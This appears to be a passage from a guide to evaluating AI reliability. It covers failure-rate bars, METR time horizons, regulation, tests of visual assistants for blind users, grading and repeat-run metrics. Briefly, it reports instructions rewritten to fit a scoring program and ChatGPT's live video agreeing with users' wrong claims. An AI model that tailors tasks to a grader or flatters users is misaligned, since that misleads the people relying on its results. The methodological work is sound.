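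A home robot needs a separate bar for each class of failure. A robot that makes 50 movements a day makes about 18,000 a year. If its owner will accept one dangerous movement in ten years, such as knocking a pan of hot oil off the stove, the bar for that class is about one failure in 180,000 movements, so more than 99.999% of movements must be free of such failures. For a harmless failure, such as leaving a toy on the floor, one in ten may be acceptable.

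The same questions about how severe the failures are and who is helping the system apply to other published figures. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, judge that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need three to five nines of reliability before the predictability of their failures stops mattering. Sacra's *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics* gives "two nines on the way to three" for delivery robots, but remote operators each watch ten or more robots, so the figure covers the robots and operators together.

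Experts also disagree about how much work an extra nine takes. Vogt's rule of thumb is that each nine takes ten times the engineering work of the last, whereas Rabanser and colleagues expect each to be about as hard as the last. Going from one nine to five would take thousands of times the original effort by Vogt's rule, but only a few times by Rabanser and colleagues' estimate. Neither offers measurements, so a developer's promise to add the missing nines by next year deserves little weight.

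### Choosing the success level

The choice of success level can change a result by a factor of ten. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes a time horizon for each model. This is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

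*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports the longest time horizon METR had measured at 50% reliability. At 80%, the model trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had reached 32 minutes. That five-minute gap may be noise, but the tenfold drop in Opus 4.5's time horizon between 50% and 80% reliability is too large to dismiss. Even at 80%, an agent fails one time in five, and few people would trust it with an unsupervised job.

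METR fits a smooth curve of success rate against task length. Extending the curve through Opus 4.5's two points gives a horizon of about seven minutes at 90% success and seven seconds at 99%, but the 99% figure is too unreliable to use. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR does expect horizons at higher success levels to grow at a similar pace.

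Success rates on individual tasks at the 50% horizon can also be far from 50%. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes METR's move in January 2026 from a set of 170 tasks to one of 228. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Both task sets consist mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so even a very long horizon shows little about how well a model can read a thermostat or click through an unfamiliar website.

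For visual work, METR has only an older, rougher estimate. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) converted published scores from other people's tests into 50% horizons. Models' horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more in software and reasoning, but 40 to 100 times shorter, or minutes at best, on OSWorld and WebArena, two tests of computer use. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, but WebArena agents did no better even though they can read a page's underlying structure as text.

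METR calls these data noisy, and they date from the spring of 2025. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as the others, which doubled every two to six months. Even if they doubled only every six months, they would be about nine times longer by now. When a developer offers results on code, the gap is still a reason to ask for results on screens and photographs.

Length may also be the wrong measure of difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for clips at least 15 times as long. METR declined to calculate a horizon for video and recommends reporting the percentage of correct answers in such cases.

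### What the law requires

None of the main laws sets a numerical reliability bar. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer with the vehicles than without them. The Department for Transport published ten draft principles in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go before Parliament next year. The government plans the secondary legislation for the second half of 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

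The department proposes to assess how a car behaves, for example whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. It reasons that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the cars will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. It rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early British trials will be too small to show whether a car meets one, local crash records are patchy, and collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise.

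That inference is the weak point. An examiner can pass a human after a short drive because people who drive well for an hour rarely make errors like mistaking a lorry for the sky. Automated cars can fail in ways that no learner would, and the department accepts that they may bring different risks. A behaviour test is a reasonable condition for allowing them on the road, but it doesn't measure how often they fail.

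The new UN rules use almost the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver". *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that manufacturers must show they meet it with a safety case, a documented argument backed by simulation, track tests and road tests, rather than by reaching fixed scores. In its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed that each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard, whether by modelling a reference driver or by assessing behaviour. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with different levels of reliability.

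These rules are not as far along as press reports suggest. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN forum had approved them in June, but the text is still a draft for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and EU members. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States, Canada and China take part through a parallel agreement that does not bind a country until that country writes its own rules.

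The EU's AI Act (2024) sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and in medical devices. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and override its output or stop it. A high-risk system that nobody could oversee would therefore break the law even if it rarely failed. These duties don't yet apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

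Automated cars in the EU come mainly under separate vehicle rules already in force, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

### A worked bar for medicine labels

Suppose an app reads medicine labels aloud to 100,000 blind people, each of whom uses it twice a day. That makes 73 million readings a year. All the figures in this example are invented, and a developer would have to find the real ones.

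The developer decides that the app may cause at most one serious injury a year among all its users. Users catch half of the dangerous misreadings because the box feels wrong or they remember a different dose. Of the wrong doses that people take, one in 50 causes serious injury. One dangerous misreading in 100 therefore causes a serious injury, so the app may make at most 100 a year. Across 73 million readings a year, that sets the bar at one dangerous misreading in 730,000, or almost six nines. An app with 99% accuracy on doses would misread a dose for each user about seven times a year.

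The bar is only as accurate as the guesses behind it. If users come to trust the app and act on 90% of its errors, the bar tightens to one in 1.3 million. If one wrong dose in twenty causes serious injury, instead of one in fifty, the bar tightens to one in 1.8 million. A pharmacist could improve the guess about injuries in an afternoon, but improving the guess about how often users act on errors requires a study of real users.

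If the finished app makes one dangerous misreading in 10,000, its error rate is 73 times what the bar allows, and it would cause about 73 serious injuries a year. Whether to release it depends on what its users do now. Suppose four in five have no help and pick the wrong box or dose one time in 200. The app would cut their error rate by a factor of 50. If the remaining fifth have sighted helpers who err once in 100,000, switching to the app would make their risk ten times higher than it is now. On the same assumptions, the whole group would suffer about 2,900 serious injuries a year without the app.

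With these figures, refusing to release the app would do far more harm than releasing it. The developer should offer it to people who have no help, advise the others to keep their helpers, and treat one in 730,000 as the target for later versions. But this conclusion depends on the one-in-200 figure. If people without help mostly skip medicines they are unsure about, they are missing doses instead of taking wrong ones, and the app could make them worse off.

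The other classes get looser bars, which might allow the app to ask for a second photograph one time in ten and misread one expiry date in 1,000.

Each bar also has to hold for every kind of packaging in the operating domain. Suppose a later version misreads one box in two million but one foil strip in 100,000, and foil makes up 5% of readings. The overall rate is about one in a million, which meets the bar, but foil misses it by a factor of seven. A user whose tablets all come in foil faces the foil error rate on every reading.

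## Test on inputs from real use

A reliability bar applies to the requests users will make, so an evaluator has to test the system on those requests or on a fair sample of them. Most published scores come from curated test sets, which are easy for developers to reuse. Even when calculated correctly, such a score can be far from the system's success rate in real use, for example in a home kitchen.

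In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) compared models' accuracy on clear and flawed photos of household products, all taken by blind and low-vision people. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly identified the product, brand and variety in 98.5% of the 729 photos without visible flaws. Its accuracy was 74.9% on the 1,130 photos with flaws, mostly blur, bad framing or rotation, and 69.4% on those with more than one flaw. Molmo, a model that anyone can download, fell from 86.8% on clear photos to 36.1% on flawed ones. A buyer who compared the two models on clear photos would have seen a gap of 12 percentage points, but the gap on flawed photos was 39.

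### Why curated scores mislead

Flawed photos are common when the photographer can't see the picture. Much of what researchers know about such photos comes from VizWiz, a collection of more than 31,000 images and spoken questions from blind people, first published in 2018. According to *BLaVe-CoT* (2025), earlier collections of questions about images were mostly designed by hand and often differed from what people ask in daily life. *HalluPrism* (2026) describes many VizWiz photos as blurry, badly framed or incomplete.

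Some of the questions also have no answer in the photo, for example because the label faces away from the camera. In the 2020 edition of VizWiz, 27% of the training questions and 32% of the validation questions were unanswerable, according to *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026). A system that gets 90% of answerable questions right but never declines to answer would be correct on only 61% of the validation questions.

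In a clinic, poor images can lead to refusals instead of wrong answers. Google developed a program that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease about as well as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes how nurses used it in 11 Thai clinics. The program rejected about a fifth of their photographs as too poor to grade, partly because some nurses worked in rooms they couldn't darken. Accuracy measured only on the gradable photographs leaves out the patients whose photographs the program rejected.

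Curated test sets often contain as many examples of the rare case as of the common one, because a test with only a few rare cases would measure accuracy on them poorly. Suppose a school-camera program, like the one that mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun, correctly classifies 99% of the guns and 99% of the harmless objects in a balanced test set. If one in 10,000 objects at the school is a gun, the program will still be 99% accurate, but it will raise about 100 false alarms for every gun it detects.

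Test material can also leak into training data. VizWiz has been online for years, and developers train their models on huge amounts of web data. Garg and colleagues took their photos from the part of VizWiz that is published with captions, so GPT-4.1 may have been trained on some of them, which would make both of its scores too high. The organisers of VizWiz keep the answers to 8,000 other questions secret and score entries online. Photos taken after a model was finished give better protection.

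Finally, people change what they ask once they have the tool. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI description tools, and more than half would mostly or always rely on AI alone when personal privacy matters most. A log of questions to sighted volunteers would therefore contain too few questions about private matters. Of the respondents, 39 mostly or always relied on AI to read medicine labels, although several of the tools warn against it. A test set collected before release can't reflect habits that users form later, so the evaluator has to collect new samples after release.

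### Draw the sample from requests

The evaluator should first define the population of uses, for example "every attempt by a blind user in Britain to identify something with the app between January and June, including attempts that end without an answer". If the app keeps logs and its users have consented, the simplest sample is a random draw from the logs. But logs leave out people who tried the app once and gave up, and they rarely record what the user wanted. Users can note what they wanted in a diary after each attempt, which also works for a system that has no logs yet.

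The sample has to include failed attempts. Of Garg and colleagues' 86 respondents, 54 usually needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted. An evaluator who kept only the last photo from each series would discard most of the difficult photos.

Every later filter can make the sample easier too. Garg and colleagues started with photos that all came from real use, but they tested only 8% of them.

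| Photos that remained | Number |
|---|---|
| The VizWiz training set | 23,431 |
| Most crowd workers could describe the photo, and it showed text | 14,398 |
| Clearly clean or clearly flawed | 8,031 |
| One product of a kind the researchers could check, with even slightly flawed photos removed from the clean group | 2,425 |
| The researchers agreed on what the product was | 1,859 |

These filters suited the researchers' aim of isolating the effects of blur, framing and rotation. But they removed the photos that most workers couldn't describe and 6,367 that were neither clearly clean nor clearly flawed. The 74.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-4.1 succeeds on all the flawed photos that blind people take.

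Rare and dangerous requests need more places in the sample than their share of use would give them. Suppose 80% of requests to a photo app are about objects and clothes, 18% about food labels and 2% about medicine labels, and the evaluator can afford to check 1,000 answers. A plain random sample would contain about 20 medicine labels. If three of those answers were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 15%, with a margin of about 16 percentage points either way. The evaluator therefore checks 400 medicine labels and fewer of everything else. (All the figures are invented.)

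| Request | Share of use | Answers checked | Wrong | Error rate | Share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and clothes | 80% | 300 | 9 | 3% | 2.4% |
| Food labels | 18% | 300 | 30 | 10% | 1.8% |
| Medicine labels | 2% | 400 | 60 | 15% | 0.3% |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 99 | | 4.5% |

The raw error rate, 99 in 1,000 or 9.9%, doesn't estimate how often the app errs in real use, because medicine questions make up 40% of the test but a smaller share of use. Multiplying each group's error rate by its share of use and adding the results gives an estimate of 4.5%. Testing extra medicine labels narrows their margin of error to 3.5 points but widens the overall margin from about 1.3 points to 1.7.

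The evaluator should report the 15% error rate for medicine labels next to the overall 4.5%, because medicine labels have their own reliability standard. The evaluator should also update the weight given to each type of request as usage changes. If users come to trust the app and medicine labels grow to 10% of requests, with food labels at 20%, the overall error rate rises to 5.6% even though the model is the same.

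For the weights to be valid, the evaluator has to sort requests into groups before looking at the answers, and each request has to keep the weight of the group it was drawn from, even if it turns out to belong in another. Weighting cannot make up for a kind of request that is missing from the sample.

### The Cornell diary study

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, run at Cornell University. The researchers built a photo app, VisionPal, that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and worked much like Microsoft's Seeing AI. Between October and December 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people each used it for two weeks. A participant took a photo, heard a one-sentence description, asked any follow-up questions, and then filled in a short survey about what the request was for and how much they trusted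 the result.

The participants made 551 entries, about two-thirds of them in homes. One woman used the app to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. A man who was moving house used it to find particular boxes. Few people designing a curated test set would have thought of either use.

The descriptions were mostly accurate, averaging 2.9 out of 3. But a description with one false detail still earns 2 points on this scale, so the average can be this high even with a fair number of errors. Of the 550 descriptions scored, 45 (about one in 12) contained at least one false detail. In an earlier diary study by the same group, which used an older kind of captioning model, only 32% of descriptions got full marks on a similar scale.

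The app did much worse on follow-up questions. Participants asked 626, and the researchers judged that 549 could be answered from the photo. The app answered 311 of these correctly and 35 correctly but incompletely. It gave 122 answers that were partly or wholly false, declined 59 times (about 11%), ignored four questions and failed to respond to 18 for technical reasons. The published error rate of 22.2% is 122 out of 549, but other denominators are just as reasonable.

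| Questions counted | Answers with false information | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 122 | 549 | 22.2% |
| Answerable, and the app answered | 122 | 468 | 26.1% |
| Answerable, about text or graphics | 54 | 156 | 34.6% |
| Answerable, about text or graphics, and the app answered | 54 | 118 | 45.8% |

The last row matters most to a user who has just heard the app read out a label. When the app did answer a question about text or graphics, nearly half its answers contained something false. The errors included wrong cooking times, addresses and medicine doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg, and a listener would struggle to notice them.

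None of these rates include the 77 unanswerable questions. The researchers observed that the app tended to give confident answers even when text was unreadable, but they didn't count how often. The app gave false information in response to 19.5% of everything participants asked if it declined all 77, and 31.8% if it invented an answer to each.

Participants' trust ratings averaged 3.76 out of 5, and only 26 of the 446 entries with a completed survey had one of the two lowest ratings. Low ratings usually came from people who could check the answer immediately. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese. The app answered that none was visible, and he would have had no reason to lower his rating if a friend nearby hadn't seen the mould.

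The study's margin of error is wider than 549 questions suggest. If each question were an independent trial, the margin around 22.2% would be about 3.5 points. But the questions came from only 20 people, and five of them asked more than 40% of the total. Someone who mostly photographs small print on curved bottles will get many wrong answers, and more questions from her reveal little about anyone else. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect:

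design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of questions per person, weighted so that people who asked more count for more, and is about 35 in this study. ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 if they are no more alike than results from different people to 1 if they are all the same. Without error counts for each person, ρ has to be guessed. At ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 2.7, so the 549 questions give about as much information as 200 independent ones, and the true error rate plausibly lies between 16% and 28%. At ρ = 0.1, the range is 15% to 30%. If 100 people had asked five or six questions each, the margin at ρ = 0.05 would have been under four percentage points, so an evaluator with a fixed budget should recruit more people instead of asking each person for more questions.

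For questions about text and graphics, the range for how often the app gave false information is about 26% to 44% at ρ = 0.05. Even the lower figure is high enough to decide, without a larger study, that this version should not read medicine labels to someone alone at home.

The study also differed from ordinary use in ways that a margin of error doesn't account for. The researchers sent daily reminders, told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, and kept the first description short to encourage questions. All the participants had used similar apps before, and 18 of the 20 lived in the United States. Beginners might take worse photos, and people who hadn't been warned might ask about medicine more often.

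### Later models and live video

GPT-4o is now an old model, so the diary study can't establish how well current apps perform. In *VIABench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and later models on 761 videos, 530 of them recorded by blind and low-vision people. On questions about the videos, GPT-4o scored 56.6 out of 100, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5 62.9. These models have successors too, but the six-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is a reason not to assume that a new model has fixed the problem.

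The videos are only partly a sample of real use. Liu and colleagues chose 530 of them from what creators had posted on sites such as YouTube. Sighted staff who had studied those recordings filmed the other 231 to imitate them. GPT-5 also graded the answers, including its own, so part of its lead may come from bias towards its own answers.

The same researchers tested whether models would warn the user about steps or obstacles without being asked, and scored both the timing and the accuracy of the warnings. GPT-5 averaged 21.9 out of 100, and on pedestrian traffic lights it scored 8.7 against Gemini's 28.7. The researchers had to feed these models the video frame by frame, so the scores don't measure a finished live product. They do show a kind of failure that a question-only test would miss, because a user who doesn't know about the steps won't ask about them.

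*(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind woman searching a blanket for a stain, first with a live voice agent and then with a sighted volunteer on the phone. The volunteer spoke up when something relevant came into view, but the agent did not start to speak in response to what the camera showed. A single case can't give a failure rate, but it shows that evaluators should check recordings for moments when something relevant came into view and the system did not speak up.

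In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) took eight blind or low-vision people to unfamiliar indoor and outdoor places, where they used ChatGPT's live video feature. It worked well for still scenes. When one man held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa, it correctly picked the one with 70%. But while people were moving, it didn't keep describing their surroundings, so they had to keep asking. It also tended to agree with users, and sometimes confirmed things that were wrong.

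Two researchers walked with each participant and stepped in when necessary. That is the right way to run such a test, but it makes the researchers a human fallback, so they should record what the system told the participant before each intervention.

Success rates alone can also hide differences that matter to users. In *Sighted by Default*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine blind and low-vision people find their way and fetch objects with Doubao, a Chinese assistant with live video, and with a prototype designed for blind users. The two had the same success rate, but tasks took an average of 92 seconds with the prototype and 117 with Doubao. The researchers attribute the difference to what they call sighted-default bias, the assumption that the user can see the scene. A sighted tester might accept "pick it up" as a correct instruction, but a blind user would still need to find out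 where the object is.

Navigation aids are still rarely tested with their intended users. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 108 relevant studies and found little work with blind and low-vision participants. It cites another review in which none of 75 systems had got beyond the prototype stage.

### Decide what the right answer was

To count errors, an evaluator has to know the right answers. That is easy with a curated set, but in real use the user often can't see the object, and it may have been thrown away by the time the evaluator looks at the log. The photo may be the only evidence left, and it can be as unclear to the evaluator as it was to the system. The easiest remedy is to record the right answer at the time, for instance by asking participants to keep the object's packaging, scan its barcode or have a sighted visitor look at it the same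 day.

**Expert labelling** works best when the photo contains the answer. Garg and colleagues first tried captions from crowd workers, but these varied in accuracy and detail. Four researchers then labelled the products, and a second person checked each label. The researchers also judged the models' answers by hand. On a trial batch, their judgements had an agreement score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

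Their labels are probably good, but they discarded photos whenever they remained unsure or couldn't agree. At this stage the number of flawed photos fell from 1,696 to 1,130, while all 729 clean ones stayed. GPT-4.1 scored 75% on the remaining flawed photos, but its score would have been 50% if it had failed on every discarded photo and 83% if it had succeeded on all of them. When experts disagree, it is better to keep the case, record how they split, and report the error rate with the disputed cases counted first as right and then as wrong. If nobody can identify the product, the correct response is to ask for another photo, and the evaluator can mark the system on whether it does.

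**Delayed outcomes** can reveal errors without a judge. One of Garg and colleagues' respondents became suspicious because a prescription was taking too long to finish, and phoned the pharmacy. Another learned that the app had misidentified her lotion when someone told her it had left a white cast on her skin. Such evidence arrives late and covers only the errors that somebody notices. If people notice 40% of wrong answers, the true total is two and a half times the number noticed, but the evaluator rarely knows what share that is. In screening programmes, doctors examine the patients whom the system refers, so they find false alarms quickly, while a missed disease may take years to appear.

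**Grading by another model** is cheap enough to cover every answer in a log. Garg and colleagues rejected it because a model may be too lenient about small differences that matter to the user, such as that between Coke Zero and Diet Coke. Simple text matching, which HalluPrism uses after standardising the wording, tends to be too strict because it can mark a correct answer wrong if the wording is unfamiliar.

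A grader's mistakes distort the measured rate in a predictable way:

measured error rate = true rate × (1 − share of wrong answers passed) + (1 − true rate) × share of right answers failed

Suppose the grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 2% of right ones. A system with a true error rate of 5% would then have a measured rate of 6.4%, which is tolerable. But a system with a true rate of 0.1% would have a measured rate of 2.1%, and nearly all the errors counted would be grading mistakes. The more reliable the system, the more accurate the grader has to be, so grading by a model alone can't show that a system meets a strict reliability requirement.

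Using a model and experts together works better than using either alone. Suppose the model grades 10,000 answers and marks 600 as wrong. Experts check all 600 and confirm that 400 are wrong. They also check a random 500 of the 9,400 that passed and find five wrong, or 1%, which suggests the model missed about 94 errors in total. The estimate is then 494 errors in 10,000, or 4.9%, and it requires 1,100 expert checks instead of 10,000. Because the random sample contained only five errors, the true share of errors among passed answers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, which puts the overall rate between about 4.3% and 6.2%. For medicine labels, where one missed error could injure someone, experts should check every answer in the sample.

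## Repeat the test and disturb the conditions

Trying each request in a sample once gives an average success rate, but it can't show whether the system would succeed on the same request tomorrow. The evaluator has to run each request several times to find out. The evaluator should also change details that ought not to matter, such as the desktop wallpaper or the wording of an instruction, and damage the inputs in the ways that real use does. A system that passes only under one fixed set of conditions has been shown to work in only a small part of its operating domain.

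### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated runs of a task with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. pass@k suits work where somebody checks several attempts and keeps a good one, as a programmer might with drafts of a function. Without a human fallback, nobody picks out the good attempt, so pass^k is the measure to use.

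If a task succeeds with probability p on each run, its pass^k is p^k. The evaluator doesn't know p, only that c of n runs succeeded, and using c/n instead gives too high a figure on average. Suppose p is 0.5 and the evaluator makes two runs. The true pass^2 is 0.25. But both runs succeed a quarter of the time, for an estimate of 1, and exactly one succeeds half the time, for an estimate of 0.25, so the estimates average 0.375. The usual estimator avoids this error:

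pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k), averaged over tasks

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from all n, and C(c,k) is the number of ways to choose them from the c successful runs. The ratio C(c,k)/C(n,k) is the share of k-run sets in which every run succeeded. For a task solved in 8 of 10 runs and k = 3, it is 56/120, or 47%. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k).

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
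|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 98% | 62% |
| 3 | 100% | 47% |
| 5 | 100% | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

These estimates are rough for any single task. A system with a true success rate of 80% on a task would still succeed ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Averaging over many tasks reduces such errors.

pass^k separates the two office agents that accuracy could not. The predictable agent, which always fails on five kinds of errand in 100, has a pass^10 of 95%. The erratic agent, which fails on any errand 5% of the time, has a pass^10 of 60%.

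k should depend on how the system is used. If an agent files the same expense claim every month and an accountant reviews the claims once a year, the relevant measure is pass^12, the probability that the agent files all twelve correctly.

The formula also assumes that every run starts from the same state. Evaluators can reset a test computer after each attempt, but an office computer keeps whatever the last attempt left behind, including half-edited files. Pan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to also measure recoverability for any system that acts on its surroundings or keeps a memory. A simple way is to start some runs from the state in which a failed run ended.

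### Computer-use agents on repeated tasks

Some agents now complete more tasks on OSWorld, the test of computer use, than the people who set the human baseline. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents could repeat their successes. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each task inside Agent S3, a program that turns a model's decisions into clicks and typing. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so it failed at least once on more than half of the tasks it could do.

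In a separate comparison with three runs per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70.2% of single runs and solved 61.2% of tasks all three times. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have solved only 0.702³, or 35%, all three times, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. After one successful run, the chance that the next two runs of the same task also succeed is 61.2/70.2, or 87%. The chance is 79% for GPT-5 and 70% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

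A demonstration is therefore some evidence that an agent can handle a task, but weak evidence that the agent can be left unsupervised. All three models have successors, so a buyer should ask for repeated runs of the version being sold, using the buyer's own tasks.

Repeated runs also need a strict definition of success. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allow in principle for scores between 0 and 1, but they count each run as either a success or a failure, which is the right choice for unattended work. An agent that fills in nine fields of a ten-field form correctly every time scores 90% with partial credit, yet it has never submitted a correct form. Its score stays at 90% even if it gets a different field wrong each time, so the score doesn't show that its errors vary. Partial credit can help a developer see whether an agent is improving, as long as nobody mixes it with full completion in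 the same comparison.

### What makes one run differ from the next

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set it to zero for three smaller models and also removed small numerical differences that arise when a server handles several requests together. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. Every model still solved fewer tasks three times than once, so other differences between attempts remained, such as in how the computer responded.

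The researchers think some randomness may help an agent adapt when the screen differs slightly from what it expects. Whatever the reason, an evaluator should test at the temperature the agent will use in deployment, because setting it to zero to get more consistent results measures a different system.

They tested the larger models with other changes. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each solved in all three runs.

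| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Two of the three runs on altered desktops | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Retries after hearing only that the attempt failed | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| Retries after hearing what was wrong | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

The altered desktops had a different cursor size, icon style, dock position and time zone, and one also had new wallpaper. The researchers call these changes cosmetic, though a time zone can change the date a program displays. Claude lost 5.5 percentage points. GPT-5 lost 3.8, which could be due to chance. Kimi was already so inconsistent on an unchanged desktop that the changes made almost no difference.

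To decide whether such a drop is real, the researchers compared the same tasks under both conditions. They counted b, the number of tasks that the agent solved every time after the change but not every time before it, and c, the number that it solved every time before but not every time after. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than one time in 20. If an agent gains 10 tasks and loses 30, the statistic is 400/40, or 10, which is strong evidence of harm. If it gains 90 and loses 110, the net loss is still 20, but the statistic is only 2. The second agent may be no worse on average, but an office that relies on one of the 110 lost tasks can no longer count on the agent to solve it every time.

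Clearer instructions helped more than setting the temperature to zero. When told to "Make Times New Roman the default Font", GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, but the scoring program checked the default for all new documents. Both readings are reasonable, but an agent that switches between them from one run to the next is unreliable even if it carries out each one perfectly.

However, part of the gain came from fitting the instructions to the scoring program. GPT-5 wrote the clearer versions with access to the scoring code, and people then corrected 25 of the 361, mostly because the new wording had made the task impossible. One task originally required the addresses of five self-service machines, but the scoring program accepted exactly three. The clearer version required three, and successes rose from zero to three out of three. A user who wanted five addresses would have been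 worse off. In another case, Claude turned off screen dimming as instructed, but the program marked it wrong because it was checking a different setting. Some of the measured unreliability is therefore caused by the test. Before blaming the agent for a task that it fails every time, an evaluator should check what the scoring program accepts.

The last two rows of the table describe an agent with a fallback. In both, something outside the agent detected the failure and allowed up to five retries. In the last row, a model playing the user also explained the mistake, using inside knowledge of what the scoring program required. An office that plans to run the agent unattended can't rely on either figure, because nobody will be there to tell it that an attempt failed.

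Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also gave agents written plans based on their earlier runs. After two rounds, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved all three times rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's share fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and recovered to 66.2% after the second. Giving an agent plans drawn from past successes changes the system, so it needs to be tested again.

### The Princeton metrics

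pass^k covers only whether the agent finishes the task. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who proposed twelve metrics of agent reliability, sort them into four groups.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same use of time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instruction |
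| Predictability | Three measures of how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule; severity of the rules broken in the rest |

To measure outcome consistency, they run each task several times and compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 0.36 if the agent solves it in 8 of 10 runs and 0 if it solves it in half of them. A task scores 1 if the agent solves it every time or fails it every time, because the metric measures only whether the runs agree.

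An earlier formula, still given in a March 2026 copy of Princeton's *Methodology*, mistakenly divided one estimate of the spread between runs by another that was always smaller unless all the runs agreed. When five runs didn't all agree, the ratio was 1.25 and the score came out at −0.25, which the program raised to zero. A task solved four times in five therefore scored the same as one solved three times in five. Four outside readers independently found the mistake, and the researchers corrected it for the final version. The readers could find it because the formula was public, which is a good reason to distrust a reliability score with a secret formula.

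Robustness is accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, changed names and data formats, and had a model reword each instruction five ways. Gains can cancel losses in this ratio, so an agent still gets a perfect score if the disturbance makes it fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed. Comparing results task by task, as in the desktop experiment, would reveal these changes.

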